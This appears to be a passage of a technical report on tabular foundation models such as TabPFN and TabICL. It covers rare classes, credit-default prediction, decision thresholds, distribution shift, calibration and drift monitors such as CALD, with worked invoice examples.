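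An older version of AutoGluon's TabPFN code keeps at least one row of each class when it drops rows, but it can still drop every row from a rare supplier. A company can avoid this by keeping all past invoices from the suppliers it needs predictions for. This doesn't distort the relation between supplier and lateness, whereas choosing rows by outcome changes the base rate.

A new supplier has no number. scikit-learn's encoder can give all unknown categories one reserved code, and according to a comment in AutoGluon's source code, TabICL also handles unknown values separately. With one reserved code, all new suppliers look identical in this column, and no context row has that code. If the code is −1, it is next to 0, the number of the alphabetically first supplier, and the model may treat every new supplier like that one.

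Target encoding is safer because it gives new suppliers the overall average, although they may be riskier than average. With a TFM, a company could relabel all suppliers with fewer than five invoices as "small supplier" in the context and use the same label for new ones. The model would then have rows to compare new suppliers with, but it would lose whatever the few invoices revealed about each small supplier.

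### Loan defaults

Banks have long had to predict rare outcomes such as loan defaults. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets with default rates from 6.7% to 40%, and 27 methods on seven datasets recording the share of each defaulted loan that the bank lost. The TFMs ran with default settings, while the other models had 20 tuning trials per fold.

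TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC for predicting default (0.764), followed by TabICLv2 (0.760). CatBoost was the best conventional model, at 0.750. The lead was small but consistent, because a TFM came first in 57 of 70 test folds and CatBoost in only 4. The lead was larger for predicting the size of the loss, where TabPFN-3 had an R² of 0.537 and CatBoost had 0.487. However, Mitra, another TFM, came last on the size of the loss and was among the weakest models on default.

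The TFMs' advantage was greatest on small samples. With nine of the loan datasets cut to 750 rows, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677. With 30,000 rows, the AUCs were 0.763 and 0.754.

However, TabPFN-3's predicted probabilities of default averaged less than the actual default rate on all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that would mean 142 more defaults than predicted. TabICLv2's average was too low on 13 datasets. CatBoost's was too high by a mean of 1.27 points, though the direction varied between datasets. Logistic regression was almost exactly right on average, so the underprediction is unlikely to be caused by a lower default rate in the context than in the test rows.

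An error of 1.42 percentage points in the average prediction implies a classwise ECE of at least 0.014, which is not unusual for a TFM. The error's consistent direction is more worrying than its size, because a bank with many portfolios would underestimate defaults in all of them and the errors would not cancel out. Baesens and colleagues consider this a minor issue for deciding which applications to approve but a serious one for managing risk. They note that banks usually calibrate predicted default rates in a separate step. That step is uncertain when defaults are rare, because a default rate estimated from 25 defaults has a standard error of about 20% of its value.

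To test the effect of rarity, they took six datasets with at least 30,000 loans and default rates above 15%. They removed defaults at random from both the training and the test data until only 0.25% of loans were defaults. All models, including CatBoost, used default settings. The table shows the average AUC:

| Default rate | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
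| 15% | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

CatBoost lost the most and fell below logistic regression. The practical difference between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost at the lowest rate is modest. If 25 of 10,000 loans default and the risk scores are bell-shaped, the 1,000 loans with the highest risk scores would include about 8 of the 25 defaults with TabPFN-3 and 7 with CatBoost.

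Rarity itself doesn't lower AUC, so the models got worse because they had fewer defaults to learn from. The smallest dataset had only about 60 defaults, split between training and testing. The result is therefore probably another case of TFMs doing well with little data. It may not hold for portfolios where defaults are naturally rare, such as loans to large companies, because those defaults may have different causes. The experiment also measured only ranking, so it is unknown whether TabPFN-3 still underestimates the default rate when defaults are this rare.

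### Moving the threshold

By default, a two-class model predicts whichever outcome has a probability above 50%, so it may never predict a rare one. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar, 2026) tests four remedies with TabPFN-2.5 on 11 two-class datasets. The rare class made up 5% to 30% of the 100 to 1,000 context rows and half of the test rows.

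| Remedy | What it does | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Predicts the rare class above 50% | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Lower threshold | Predicts the rare class above its share of the context | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Downsampling | Drops common rows until the classes are equal | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Synthetic rows | Adds simulated rows of the rare class | 69.1% | 40.7% |
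| Oversampling | Repeats rows of the rare class | 62.1% | 25.9% |

Lowering the threshold worked about as well as downsampling and used all the data. Downsampling shortens the context, so predictions take less compute. The study did not include boosted trees, so it doesn't show which kind of model benefits more.

The test McDowell and colleagues used can't support their conclusion that TabPFN's probabilities are biased towards the common class when the context is unbalanced, because a perfectly calibrated model would look biased too. If the rare class makes up 10% of the context and a row's values don't help predict its class, the model should give that row a 10% probability of belonging to the rare class. In a test set with equal classes, half of such rows belong to the rare class, so 10% looks too low. In their threshold experiments, balanced accuracy peaked when the threshold was near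 the rare class's share of the context, as it should if the probabilities are roughly right for that context.

The failure of oversampling is more surprising. TabPFN did worse with it than with no remedy at all, whereas in a simple weighted vote, ten copies of each rare row would multiply the rare class's weight by ten and act like a lower threshold. As McDowell and colleagues also suggest, this is probably because exact copies make the rare class look concentrated at a few points, so new cases that lie slightly elsewhere no longer seem to belong to it.

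A lower threshold is enough when the probabilities are calibrated and the company only needs a decision. The best threshold depends on costs. If checking an invoice costs €20 and an undetected fraud costs €1,000, the company should check every invoice with a fraud probability above 2%. If the probabilities rank the invoices correctly but are too high or too low, the company can choose the threshold on held-back invoices. In the example with the foreign suppliers, no threshold helps, because all 10,000 invoices have the same probability.

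Reweighting methods such as downsampling, class weights in boosted trees and TabPFN's "balance_probabilities" option shift predicted probabilities to what they would be if both outcomes were equally common. If 5% of invoices are actually paid late, an invoice with a 5% chance of lateness moves to 50% and one with a 20% chance moves to 83%. Adding up these probabilities to forecast the number of late payments can therefore give thousands instead of hundreds.

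If the company knows the real rate of late invoices, it can correct the probabilities predicted after downsampling to equal classes by multiplying the odds by the real ratio of late to punctual invoices. For example, a predicted probability of 80% means odds of 4. If 5% of invoices are really late, multiplying by 5/95 gives odds of 0.21, or a probability of 17%.

Prior Labs tells users that TabPFN is "inherently robust to imbalance" and offers the balancing option for those who want to optimise balanced accuracy. The results of McDowell and colleagues don't support the claim of robustness for the default yes-or-no predictions, which were right for only 44.6% of the class they predicted less accurately. A company that needs both decisions and probabilities should leave the balancing option off and lower the decision threshold.

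### Accuracy for the worst group

Kim, Jo and Chae also tested what happens to small groups in real data. They used five public datasets and census data on income from three US states. The table shows accuracy averaged over groups and accuracy for the worst group:

| Model | Arizona income: average | Arizona income: worst group | Five datasets: average | Five datasets: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
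| TabPFN-3 | 78.2% | 59.9% | 73.8% | 47.9% |
| XGBoost | 77.6% | 59.0% | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| CatBoost | 77.4% | 58.3% | 72.8% | 46.0% |
| TabPFN-3, adapted | 78.8% | 70.4% | 79.3% | 72.6% |

TabPFN-3 performs poorly on its worst groups, though slightly better than the boosted trees. TabPFN-3.5 is barely better and scores 49.3% for the worst group on the five datasets.

These figures don't prove that the probabilities are wrong, because each group is defined by both a personal attribute and the outcome. One group might be women with high incomes. If only a minority of women have high incomes and the table doesn't show which ones, a calibrated model gets this whole group wrong, just as it never picked plant B in the earlier shipping example.

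The adaptation in the last row needs no information about the groups. Kim, Jo and Chae cluster the labelled rows within each outcome and train the model to reduce its loss on the clusters where the loss is highest. They change only 8,320 of TabPFN-3's weights, or 0.016%. These weights rescale the query row's vector before the decoder compares it with the context rows, so they affect only how much each context row counts. In the simulation, adaptation raised the weight on a minority row's own group from 23% to 56% and lowered it for majority rows from 97% to 64%. On the five datasets, adaptation took 24 seconds on average, while ordinary fine-tuning took 214 seconds and left worst-group accuracy at 48.0%.

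Part of the gain may come from an effect similar to lowering the threshold. Worst-group accuracy rose by 37 points on a bank-marketing dataset whose standard version has only about 12% positive outcomes. On the income data, where outcomes are more evenly balanced, it rose by only 4 points on average when the researchers trained and tested within a single state, and in Massachusetts it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

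The study measured accuracy but not calibration. Training on the worst clusters gives them extra weight, which could distort the probabilities as other reweighting does. A company that adds up probabilities should check them on held-out rows with the real mix of outcomes before using an adapted model. A company that needs only yes-or-no decisions could first try lowering the threshold, which takes less work than adapting the model.

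## What happens when the data change after deployment?

Like other models, tabular foundation models (TFMs) usually become less accurate when new rows differ from the labelled rows in their context. The loss was small in many published tests, but in another, TabPFN-2.5's accuracy fell from 90% to 7%. A company can update a TFM without retraining by replacing the context, but it first has to wait for labelled rows from after the change. There is no good evidence that boosted trees handle such changes better.

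### Three kinds of change

New invoices can differ from past ones in three ways:

| Kind of change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of invoice is | The company expands abroad, and foreign invoices rise from 20% to 40% of the total |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is | A gang sends five times as many fake invoices as before, and they look like the earlier fakes |
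| Concept shift | How often a given kind of invoice has a given outcome | A large customer runs short of cash and starts to pay four weeks late |

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the known columns, p(x), but not the distribution of the outcome given those columns, p(y | x). Label shift changes the distribution of the outcome, p(y), but not p(x | y). Concept shift changes p(y | x). Real events often combine these shifts. In a recession, orders get smaller, more customers pay late, and some of the late payers are companies that always used to pay on time.

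Concept shift is the hardest to handle because the inputs may not show it. If the large customer's new invoices look exactly like the old ones, the model will make the same predictions with the same confidence as before.

### Why TFMs are exposed

Most synthetic priors draw context and query rows from the same process, so networks trained on them don't learn to account for changes in customers' habits between the two. *When to Trust a PFN* concludes that the accuracy of such networks can fall without visible signs.

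The prior described in *TabPFN-3* is a partial exception, since it simulates some changes over time and some query rows outside the range of the context. Those rows train the network to extrapolate, which most tree models can't do. A decision tree treats all values above its highest split alike, so if the largest past order was €50,000, an order for €500,000 gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical order for €50,000.

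Prior Labs also offers a separate TabPFN-3 checkpoint (a downloadable file with the model's weights and settings) for query rows outside the range of the context. This out-of-distribution (OOD) checkpoint has the same weights as the default model and differs only in preprocessing, according to Prior Labs' *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*. A common preprocessing step replaces each value with its rank among the context values, and its usual form gives every value above the context maximum the same top rank. The OOD checkpoint for regression uses a version that extrapolates instead. This could help with unusually large orders, but not with concept shift. Prior Labs lists the checkpoint as experimental and recommends starting with the default model.

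### Nine TFMs on three shifted datasets

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of TabPFN and two versions of TabICL, as well as Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. It used three datasets from TableShift, an older benchmark that provides one test set from the same source as the training rows and another from a different source.

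| Dataset | Task | Context rows | What differs in the shifted test set | Loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Predict whether a US citizen votes | 37,548 | Southern states instead of other regions | smallest |
| HELOC | Predict whether a borrower repays a home-equity loan | 2,220 | Share of borrowers who repay | medium |
| Childhood Lead | Predict high lead levels in a child's blood | 11,807 | Household poverty level | largest |

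The losses in AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. A loss of 0.06 means the model wrongly orders 6 more of every 100 pairs of positive and negative cases. Models with a higher AUC on unshifted rows generally had a higher AUC on shifted rows too, as earlier research had found for conventional models. On HELOC, however, TabICL and TabICLv2 were average on unshifted rows and best on shifted ones, and Mitra lost the most. TabFM and LimiX have no results on Voting because they needed too much computation.

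The smallest losses may be due to chance. HELOC has only 278 unshifted test rows, so an AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of at least 0.03. Loza and colleagues report that every model got worse on every dataset, but their breakdown by type of pretraining data includes some models that did slightly better after the shift. That breakdown is also unreliable because they count TabPFN and TabFM as pretrained on real tables. Prior Labs pretrained TabPFN-3 only on simulated tables, and Loza and colleagues themselves mention only synthetic data when describing TabFM.

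AUC is also a poor measure of the harm from label shift. If late payers become more common but look the same as before, the model still ranks a randomly chosen late payer above a randomly chosen punctual one as often as it did before. The AUC therefore stays the same, while the predicted probabilities of late payment become too low.

### From a gain of nine points to a near-total failure

*When to Trust a PFN* covers a wider range of changes. It measured TabPFN's accuracy with 1,024 context rows on 14 datasets, seven of them ordinary tables. These are the results for six of the seven:

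| Dataset | Context | Shifted query rows | Accuracy, unshifted | Accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men | Women | 82.0% | 91.4% |
| Credit Default | University degree | Graduate degree | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| Folktables income | One set of US states | Another set | 79.9% | 76.8% |
| Bank Marketing | Before September 2008 | After September 2008 | 90.2% | 85.9% |
| UCI Heart | Some hospitals | Other hospitals | 82.4% | 66.8% |
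| Covertype | Forest at 2,000–2,500 m | Forest above 3,000 m | 90.4% | 6.9% |

On Adult Income, the change made the task easier. Few women in these 1994 records had a high income, so predicting a low income was usually right.

Bank Marketing most closely resembles a company's situation, because its data are split at the collapse of Lehman Brothers, after which interest rates and consumer confidence changed abruptly. The study classes the drop of about 4 points as benign because it is just below a noise threshold of 4.8 points. That threshold is very cautious, and the drop is probably real, since it is more than three times its standard error with about 1,280 test rows on each side of the split.

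The Covertype result is worse than random guessing among the dataset's seven forest types. Different species grow above 3,000 metres, and a TFM can hardly predict classes that have few or no context rows. The business equivalent would be using past office-supply orders to predict which supplier will deliver a turbine part.

### Corrupted query rows

Sometimes the data export changes even though the customers stay the same. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026), Perciballi, Fall and colleagues simulated this with six datasets on gut bacteria. They left the context unchanged and altered the query rows only in columns that mattered little for the diagnosis. In separate tests, they removed columns with high values, turned small values into zeros, and replaced zeros with values from elsewhere in the same column.

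All three changes made the six tabular foundation models (TFMs) less accurate. Replacing values with zeros reduced accuracy the most, and it hurt the TFMs more than a random forest. This matters to companies because a software update can easily start writing zeros into fields that used to have values.

The result may be less bad for ordinary tables, however. Each row in these datasets lists the shares of different bacteria, which must add up to 1, so Perciballi and colleagues rescaled the whole row after each change, which also changed the important columns. The datasets were also small, with at most 344 samples.

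### Drift-Resilient TabPFN

If standard priors leave out change, developers can add it. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, did this by generating training tables in four steps:

1. Draw a causal graph in which each arrow has a weight that determines how strongly one variable affects another.
2. Draw a second causal model that takes the time period as input and outputs changes to some of those weights.
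3. Generate rows for successive periods using the changed weights.
4. Train the network to predict labels in later periods from labelled rows in earlier ones, with the period as an additional input.

The network can then learn to continue a trend. If the late-payment rate for one type of invoice was 10% in January, 14% in February and 18% in March, a model that ignores time might predict the average, 14%, for April. A model that extends the trend would predict 22%. The second prediction is more accurate if the rise continues, but 8 points too high if the rate falls back to 14%.

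Helli and colleagues tested the model on 18 small datasets, of which 10 were real and 8 were synthetic toy problems. The baselines included XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, the original TabPFN and several methods designed for change over time. The model's accuracy was 0.744, compared with 0.688 for the strongest baseline, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786. It was also better calibrated.

*When to Trust a PFN* later found the opposite. On its 14 datasets, one of which it encoded in two ways, Drift-Resilient TabPFN lowered accuracy on the shifted rows by 1.4 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence about business tables, because half of the datasets are images or texts converted into numbers, and the average loss on those was 2.8 points. On the seven ordinary tables, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average, entirely because of a 3.8-point gain on Covertype.

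The later test was also poorly suited to the method, because most of its splits compare places or groups of people and the context therefore has no trend to extend. The exception is Bank Marketing, where the two models were equally accurate. The standard model was also newer than Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which builds on the first TabPFN and was less accurate even on unshifted rows in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Training on simulated change probably helps when the real change is gradual and resembles the simulation, but it shouldn't be expected to help with other kinds. No one seems to have compared Drift-Resilient TabPFN with the time-dependent prior of TabPFN-3 on the same data.

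### Do boosted trees cope better?

Loza and colleagues ran no boosted trees, so their study can't answer this. The most direct comparison comes from irrigation planning. Cagiano, Seyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling*, trained models to predict the water height that a slow physical simulation would calculate for each spot in a field. They then tested them on a section of field that was absent from the labelled data, much as a company might apply a model to a new warehouse. The table shows R²:

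| New section | Best boosted trees | Best neural network | Best TFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.585 | 0.564 | 0.589 |
| B | 0.463 | 0.455 | 0.438 |
| C | 0.647 | 0.609 | 0.684 |

For new irrigation scenarios on a familiar section, the best TFM reached 0.93 to 0.96. Part of the difference between familiar and new sections comes from the coordinates, which identify spots in a familiar section but are meaningless in a new one, so Cagiano and colleagues removed them for the transfer test. Customer numbers in an invoice table have the same problem. TabPFN-3 with the OOD preprocessing appears to be the best model on section C. The comparison with trees slightly favours the TFMs, because the TFM column shows the best of five models and the trees column the best of three.

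Studies from before the current TFMs did not find boosted trees especially robust either. According to the survey by Helli and colleagues, methods designed for shifted data did not consistently beat boosted trees in TableShift's original tests of 19 kinds of model. In another benchmark, WhyShift, boosted trees did better than other models but still lost accuracy on shifted data. In a third, Wild-Tab, boosted trees did no better than ordinary neural networks on three large regression datasets.

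*TabPFN*, a 2025 paper that explains the model to statisticians, found that TabPFN v2, without any adjustment, sometimes outperformed methods built for covariate shift. On new groups and later periods in BeyondArena, tuned neural networks were stronger competitors to TFMs than boosted trees were. A company should therefore choose between trees and TFMs by testing both on its most recent data.

### Refreshing the context

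After a change, new labelled rows have to outweigh the old ones, so adding rows may not be enough, as the earlier coin example shows. If a coin lands heads in 80 of 100 flips, the predicted probability of heads is 81/102, or 0.79. A fair coin then replaces it and lands heads in 10 of the next 20 flips. The prediction from all 120 flips is still 91/122, or 0.75, while the prediction from only the last 20 is 11/22, or 0.5.

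Deleting old rows also has a cost, because fewer rows mean more noise. Suppose the late-payment rate for some kind of invoice is around 20% and rises by one percentage point a month. A company estimates next month's rate from the average of the last m months, with n invoices of this kind per month. The average lags (m + 1)/2 points behind, and its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / (n × m)). Combining the two gives the typical error in percentage points:

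| Months used | 50 invoices a month | 5,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 12.6 | 12.5 |

Four months of data is best with 50 invoices a month, and one month is enough with 5,000. If the rate were stable, 24 months would be best in both cases. A TFM that receives the invoice date might learn to give recent rows more weight, so with a long context it could do better than a plain average. Seasonal patterns are another reason to keep at least a year of data.

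No published test of current TFMs seems to compare a context of only recent rows with a longer one that also includes older rows. The closest evidence is in *TabPFN-3*, where performance improved when Prior Labs increased the context from 100,000 to a million rows on four large datasets, three of them with temporal splits. But Prior Labs chose the smaller contexts at random, so the test doesn't show whether the newest 100,000 rows would have worked better than the full million. A company can find out for its own data by giving the model only what was available three months ago, trying several context lengths, and comparing the predictions with what has happened since.

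Refreshing a tabular foundation model with new data is quick. TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds per pass to process a million context rows on a high-end H100 graphics processor, or 14 minutes for the default eight passes. The company can run this overnight and store the result. Refitting boosted trees with their existing settings is also quick, so the foundation model saves much time only if the trees would need a new search for good settings.

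The wait for labels is a more serious delay. With 30-day payment terms, nobody knows whether a payment is late until a month after the invoice date. Adding recent invoices as soon as customers pay them would bias the context toward on-time payments. If customers have already paid 400 of this month's 1,000 invoices, all 400 are on time, and it would look as if customers had stopped paying late. The company should add a month's invoices only once all of them are past their due date, so its newest usable rows will always be at least a month old.

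### What change does to calibration

Under covariate shift, the mix of invoices changes but the late-payment rate for each kind stays the same. Probabilities that are right for every kind of invoice therefore stay right, but a model that is calibrated only on average can become miscalibrated. Suppose 5% of domestic invoices and 30% of foreign ones are late, and a model gives every invoice a 10% chance of being late. The model is calibrated when 20% of invoices are foreign. If that share rises to 40%, the real rate becomes 15%, and a treasurer who expects 100 late payments out of 1,000 gets 150.

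Label shift makes all the probabilities wrong, but a simple formula can correct them. If fake invoices become five times as common and otherwise look the same, the odds of fraud are five times as high for every invoice. A predicted 10% should then be 36%. To make this correction, the company has to know the new fraud rate, which again means waiting for labels. Concept shift has no such formula, since the probabilities may be too high for some customers and too low for others.

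There is little direct evidence on how well calibrated current TFMs are after the data change, because Loza and colleagues measured only AUC and *When to Trust a PFN* reports only accuracy for its shifted data. But accuracy can still give a lower limit on the expected calibration error (ECE), which is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On Covertype, which has seven classes, the model always gives its top class a probability of at least 14%, so with an accuracy of 6.9% the ECE must be at least 0.07. On Bank Marketing, if the model's average confidence stayed near 90%, the ECE rose to at least 0.04, about twice the median for recent TFMs on unshifted data. A temperature fitted on rows from before the change would not correct this.

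### What change does to prediction intervals

All three kinds of change violate the assumption behind the conformal guarantee. In the earlier example, intervals covered 95% of domestic invoices and 70% of foreign ones, so average coverage was 90% when 20% of invoices were foreign. If the foreign share rises to 40%, average coverage falls to 85%, even though coverage within each group stays the same.

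Concept shift can do more damage. Suppose prediction errors are normally distributed and intervals of plus or minus 12 days cover 90% of payments. If all customers start to pay a week later, coverage drops to 75%. The share of payments that arrive after the upper end of the interval rises from 5% to about 25%, so a company that relies on that upper end to plan its cash would run short far more often than it expects.

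Weighting the held-back rows can restore coverage under covariate shift. If foreign invoices have gone from 20% to 40% of the total, each foreign row counts double and each domestic row counts 0.75. The company then picks the error that 90% of the total weight falls below. It can do this without new labels if it knows how the mix has changed.

After concept shift, the company has to recompute the correction from recent labelled rows. Those rows are also the most useful ones to include in the model's context, so a company with only a few hundred of them has to choose between better predictions and more reliable intervals.

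## Can a user tell when a prediction should not be trusted?

A user can identify some untrustworthy predictions, but not all. A TFM's low confidence flags many doubtful predictions, but its confidence can stay high when customers change their behaviour or when the right answer is missing from the context. Monitors can detect unfamiliar data before any labels arrive, but the main ones assess whole batches or tables, not single predictions. A company therefore has to test a model on its own data before relying on it, and keep comparing predictions with outcomes afterwards.

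### Withholding low-confidence predictions

The simplest safeguard is to act only on confident predictions and send the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow (1970), who worked out when withholding an answer is better than risking an error. As with the fraud threshold earlier, the cut-off depends on costs. If checking an invoice by hand costs €5 and a wrong prediction costs €50, the company should withhold every prediction with confidence below 0.9, because accepting one would cost more than €5 on average.

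Withholding low-confidence predictions works well if the model is calibrated. Suppose 700 of 1,000 invoices have a confidence of 0.95 and 300 have a confidence of 0.65. The model makes 35 + 105 = 140 errors, a rate of 14%. Withholding the 300 lowers the error rate on the rest to 5%, but those 300 must be checked manually. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between the share of cases the model answers and the average loss on those cases.

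A miscalibrated model can still be useful here if its errors are concentrated among its least confident predictions and the company sets the threshold on held-back invoices.

Withholding low-confidence predictions fails when wrong predictions are as confident as right ones. In the earlier example of foreign suppliers with incomplete paperwork, every invoice had a confidence of 0.95, so no threshold could separate those suppliers' invoices from the rest. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and language datasets that withholding predictions can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and that it lowered accuracy for some groups.

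The same could happen with invoices. Suppose a model has learned that large customers pay on time, which is true of domestic customers but not of foreign ones. Its most confident predictions about foreign customers are then mostly wrong:

| Invoices | Accuracy on all | Accuracy where confidence is at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 900 domestic | 89% (799 of 900) | 97% (679 of 700) |
| 100 foreign | 42% (42 of 100) | 30% (18 of 60) |
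| All 1,000 | 84% | 92% |

A company that looks only at the bottom row would conclude that the safeguard works.

Confidence can also be high for rows unlike anything in the context. When a query row resembles no context row, a decoder like TabPFN-3's falls back on the overall share of each label. If 95% of past invoices were paid on time, the model would predict "on time" with confidence 0.95 for a completely unfamiliar invoice. *When to Trust a PFN* derives a similar result for an idealised network with one attention layer, in which all sufficiently unfamiliar rows get the same prediction. Real TFMs, which have many layers, show the same tendency. In TabPFN-2.5, the internal representations of query rows from Covertype's high-altitude forest plots were only about half as spread out as those of ordinary rows.

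### How the CALD monitor works

*When to Trust a PFN*, from November 2026, proposes a monitor that needs no labels for the new data. It is called CALD, for Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement, and it works as follows:

1. Hold back some labelled past invoices, called anchors. Keep the anchors and the context fixed from now on.
2. Take a batch of 128 other past invoices and record the class that the TFM predicts for each.
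3. Tune the TFM's decoder for 50 small steps with two aims: to predict the anchors' true labels, and to move probability away from the classes recorded in step 2. With two classes, the second aim means turning every "late" into "on time" and vice versa.
4. Record the log-loss on the anchors, restore the original decoder, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh batches until there are K recorded losses, for example 50.
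5. When a batch of new invoices arrives, run the same tuning on it. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss is lower than about 95% of the recorded losses.

The tuned decoder serves only to produce this loss, so the predictions that the company uses don't change.

It may seem odd that a low loss is the bad sign. If the new invoices resemble the anchors, the two aims conflict, because a decoder that reverses its answers for the batch will also tend to reverse them for similar anchors. The anchor loss therefore stays high. If the network represents the new invoices very differently, the decoder can reverse its answers for them without disturbing the anchors, and the anchor loss falls. For small steps, the change in anchor loss per step is approximately

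−η‖gₐ‖² − η⟨gₐ, gₑ⟩

where η is the step size, gₐ is the gradient of the anchor loss and gₑ is the gradient of the disagreement loss. The product ⟨gₐ, gₑ⟩ is negative when the two aims pull the decoder in opposite directions. Suppose η is 0.01 and ‖gₐ‖² is 1. With a product of −0.6, as might happen for a familiar batch, the anchor loss falls by 0.004 per step. With a product of zero it falls by 0.01.

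The conflict also depends on how confident the model is about the batch, since a confident prediction is harder to reverse. CALD can therefore ignore some harmless changes. If a company simply gets more orders of a familiar kind, the model remains confident and represents the new rows much like the anchors, so the loss stays in its usual range. The researchers tested this on simulated data with two columns. Rotating the boundary between the classes causes errors, and larger rotations set off more alarms. Moving the data a short way along the boundary, which causes no errors, did not set off more alarms, but moving the data further did.

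A monitor of this kind can't always tell whether a change in the data will make the model less accurate. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of domestic invoices and 30% of foreign ones. If the foreign share rises from 20% to 30%, the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%. If the foreign share falls from 20% to 10%, the error rate falls to 7.5%. Both changes are the same size, so telling which one is harmful requires knowing which invoices the model gets wrong more often.

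### False alarms and detection rates

If nothing has changed, the new batch's loss is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the K recorded losses, as in conformal prediction. With α as the share of recorded losses that counts as unusually low, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

α + 1/(K + 1)

With α = 0.05 and K = 50, this bound is 0.05 + 1/51, or 7.0%. A company that checks one batch every working day could expect up to 17 false alarms a year. Recording 200 losses instead of 50 would lower the bound only to 5.5%. In tests without any change, the actual false alarm rate averaged 6.5% over six datasets.

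The researchers compared CALD with 15 other monitors on 14 datasets. They counted a change as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which was the case for seven datasets. The table shows averages for CALD and three of its rivals:

| Monitor | Alarm rate, harmful changes | Silence rate, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICLv2 | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN-2.5 | 77% | 47% |
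| The model's own confidence | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| D-MMD (tests for any difference in the data) | 94% | 17% |

CALD had the best balance with TabICLv2. With TabPFN-2.5, it did worse overall than the model's own confidence, which takes almost no effort to track. The paper's favourable summary often relies on the better of the two CALD versions on each dataset. The researchers also chose the step size for each dataset using data they knew had changed. A company couldn't do this, and the false-alarm bound doesn't cover it, but a fixed step size gave almost the same detection performance on average.

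Only two of the seven ordinary business-like or medical tables had harmful changes. CALD raised an alarm for every Covertype batch and for 71% of the batches in a heart-disease dataset. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. CALD flagged nearly every batch of Bank Marketing data from after September 2008, where the accuracy loss was probably real.

The same paper also tests a simpler signal, the average probability that the model gave to the true labels of past rows minus its average confidence on the new batch. On 15 dataset versions, with TabPFN-2.5 and a fixed step size for CALD, this confidence signal detected 97% of harmful batches and raised no alarm on 76% of harmless ones. The corresponding figures for CALD were 80% and 50%. Requiring both alarms at once detected 77% of harmful batches and avoided false alarms on 83% of harmless ones. A company could therefore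 start with the confidence signal and add CALD if it gets too many false alarms. However, overconfidence in the model would suppress the warning.

### What CALD cannot detect

CALD tests each batch of 128 predictions as a whole, so an alarm doesn't show which predictions are wrong, and a handful of strange invoices may not set it off. It also uses only the input columns. In a test that changed the relation between columns and labels but left the columns alone, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD was no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. It would likewise miss a large customer that suddenly starts to pay late.

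A theorem about CALD guarantees a lower average anchor loss on changed data, but only if the network represents the new rows and the anchors very differently. The estimated similarity was at least 0.50 on all ten datasets tested, and the permitted maximum never exceeded 0.01, so none of them met the condition. The conflict between the two aims was still weaker on changed data in nine of the ten cases, which suggests that the mechanism is real. The evidence that CALD detects changes therefore comes from these experiments and not from the proof. The false-alarm bound doesn't depend on this theorem.

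Running CALD takes about 8 seconds per batch with TabPFN-2.5 on an H100 graphics processor and 3 seconds with TabICLv2. It requires access to the model's weights, so a company can't use it with hosted services that return only predictions. Monitoring is still useful for a model trained on simulated change, such as Drift-Resilient TabPFN, because the real change may not resemble the simulated one.

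### Reading reliability from internal representations

Another approach is to look inside the network for signs that a whole table is too hard for it. In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) followed the query rows through the 12 layers of TabPFN v2. In each layer, they linked every row to its four nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation, then tracked how the linked rows formed clusters and loops across layers. They expected the rows to form a few lasting clusters if the task was easy and many short-lived ones if it was hard.

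The researchers used simulated data, for which the true probabilities are known, and measured the average gap between the model's confidence and the true probability of the predicted class. The largest experiment used 6,667 context rows and 5,000 query rows lying on a distorted circle. As the researchers made the task harder, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.24 and the number of clusters more than doubled. The rank correlation between the gap and the number of clusters was 0.92.

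This result is limited evidence because the number of clusters had a correlation of 0.94 with the difficulty level. Within a single kind of task, almost anything that grows with difficulty would correlate with the errors. A fairer test is the 180 smaller runs on six different shapes, where the correlation between clusters and the confidence gap was only 0.51. The signal based on loops had a positive correlation with the error rate for five shapes, though one of these correlations was not significant. For the sixth shape, a knot, the correlation was −0.47, so more loops went with fewer errors.

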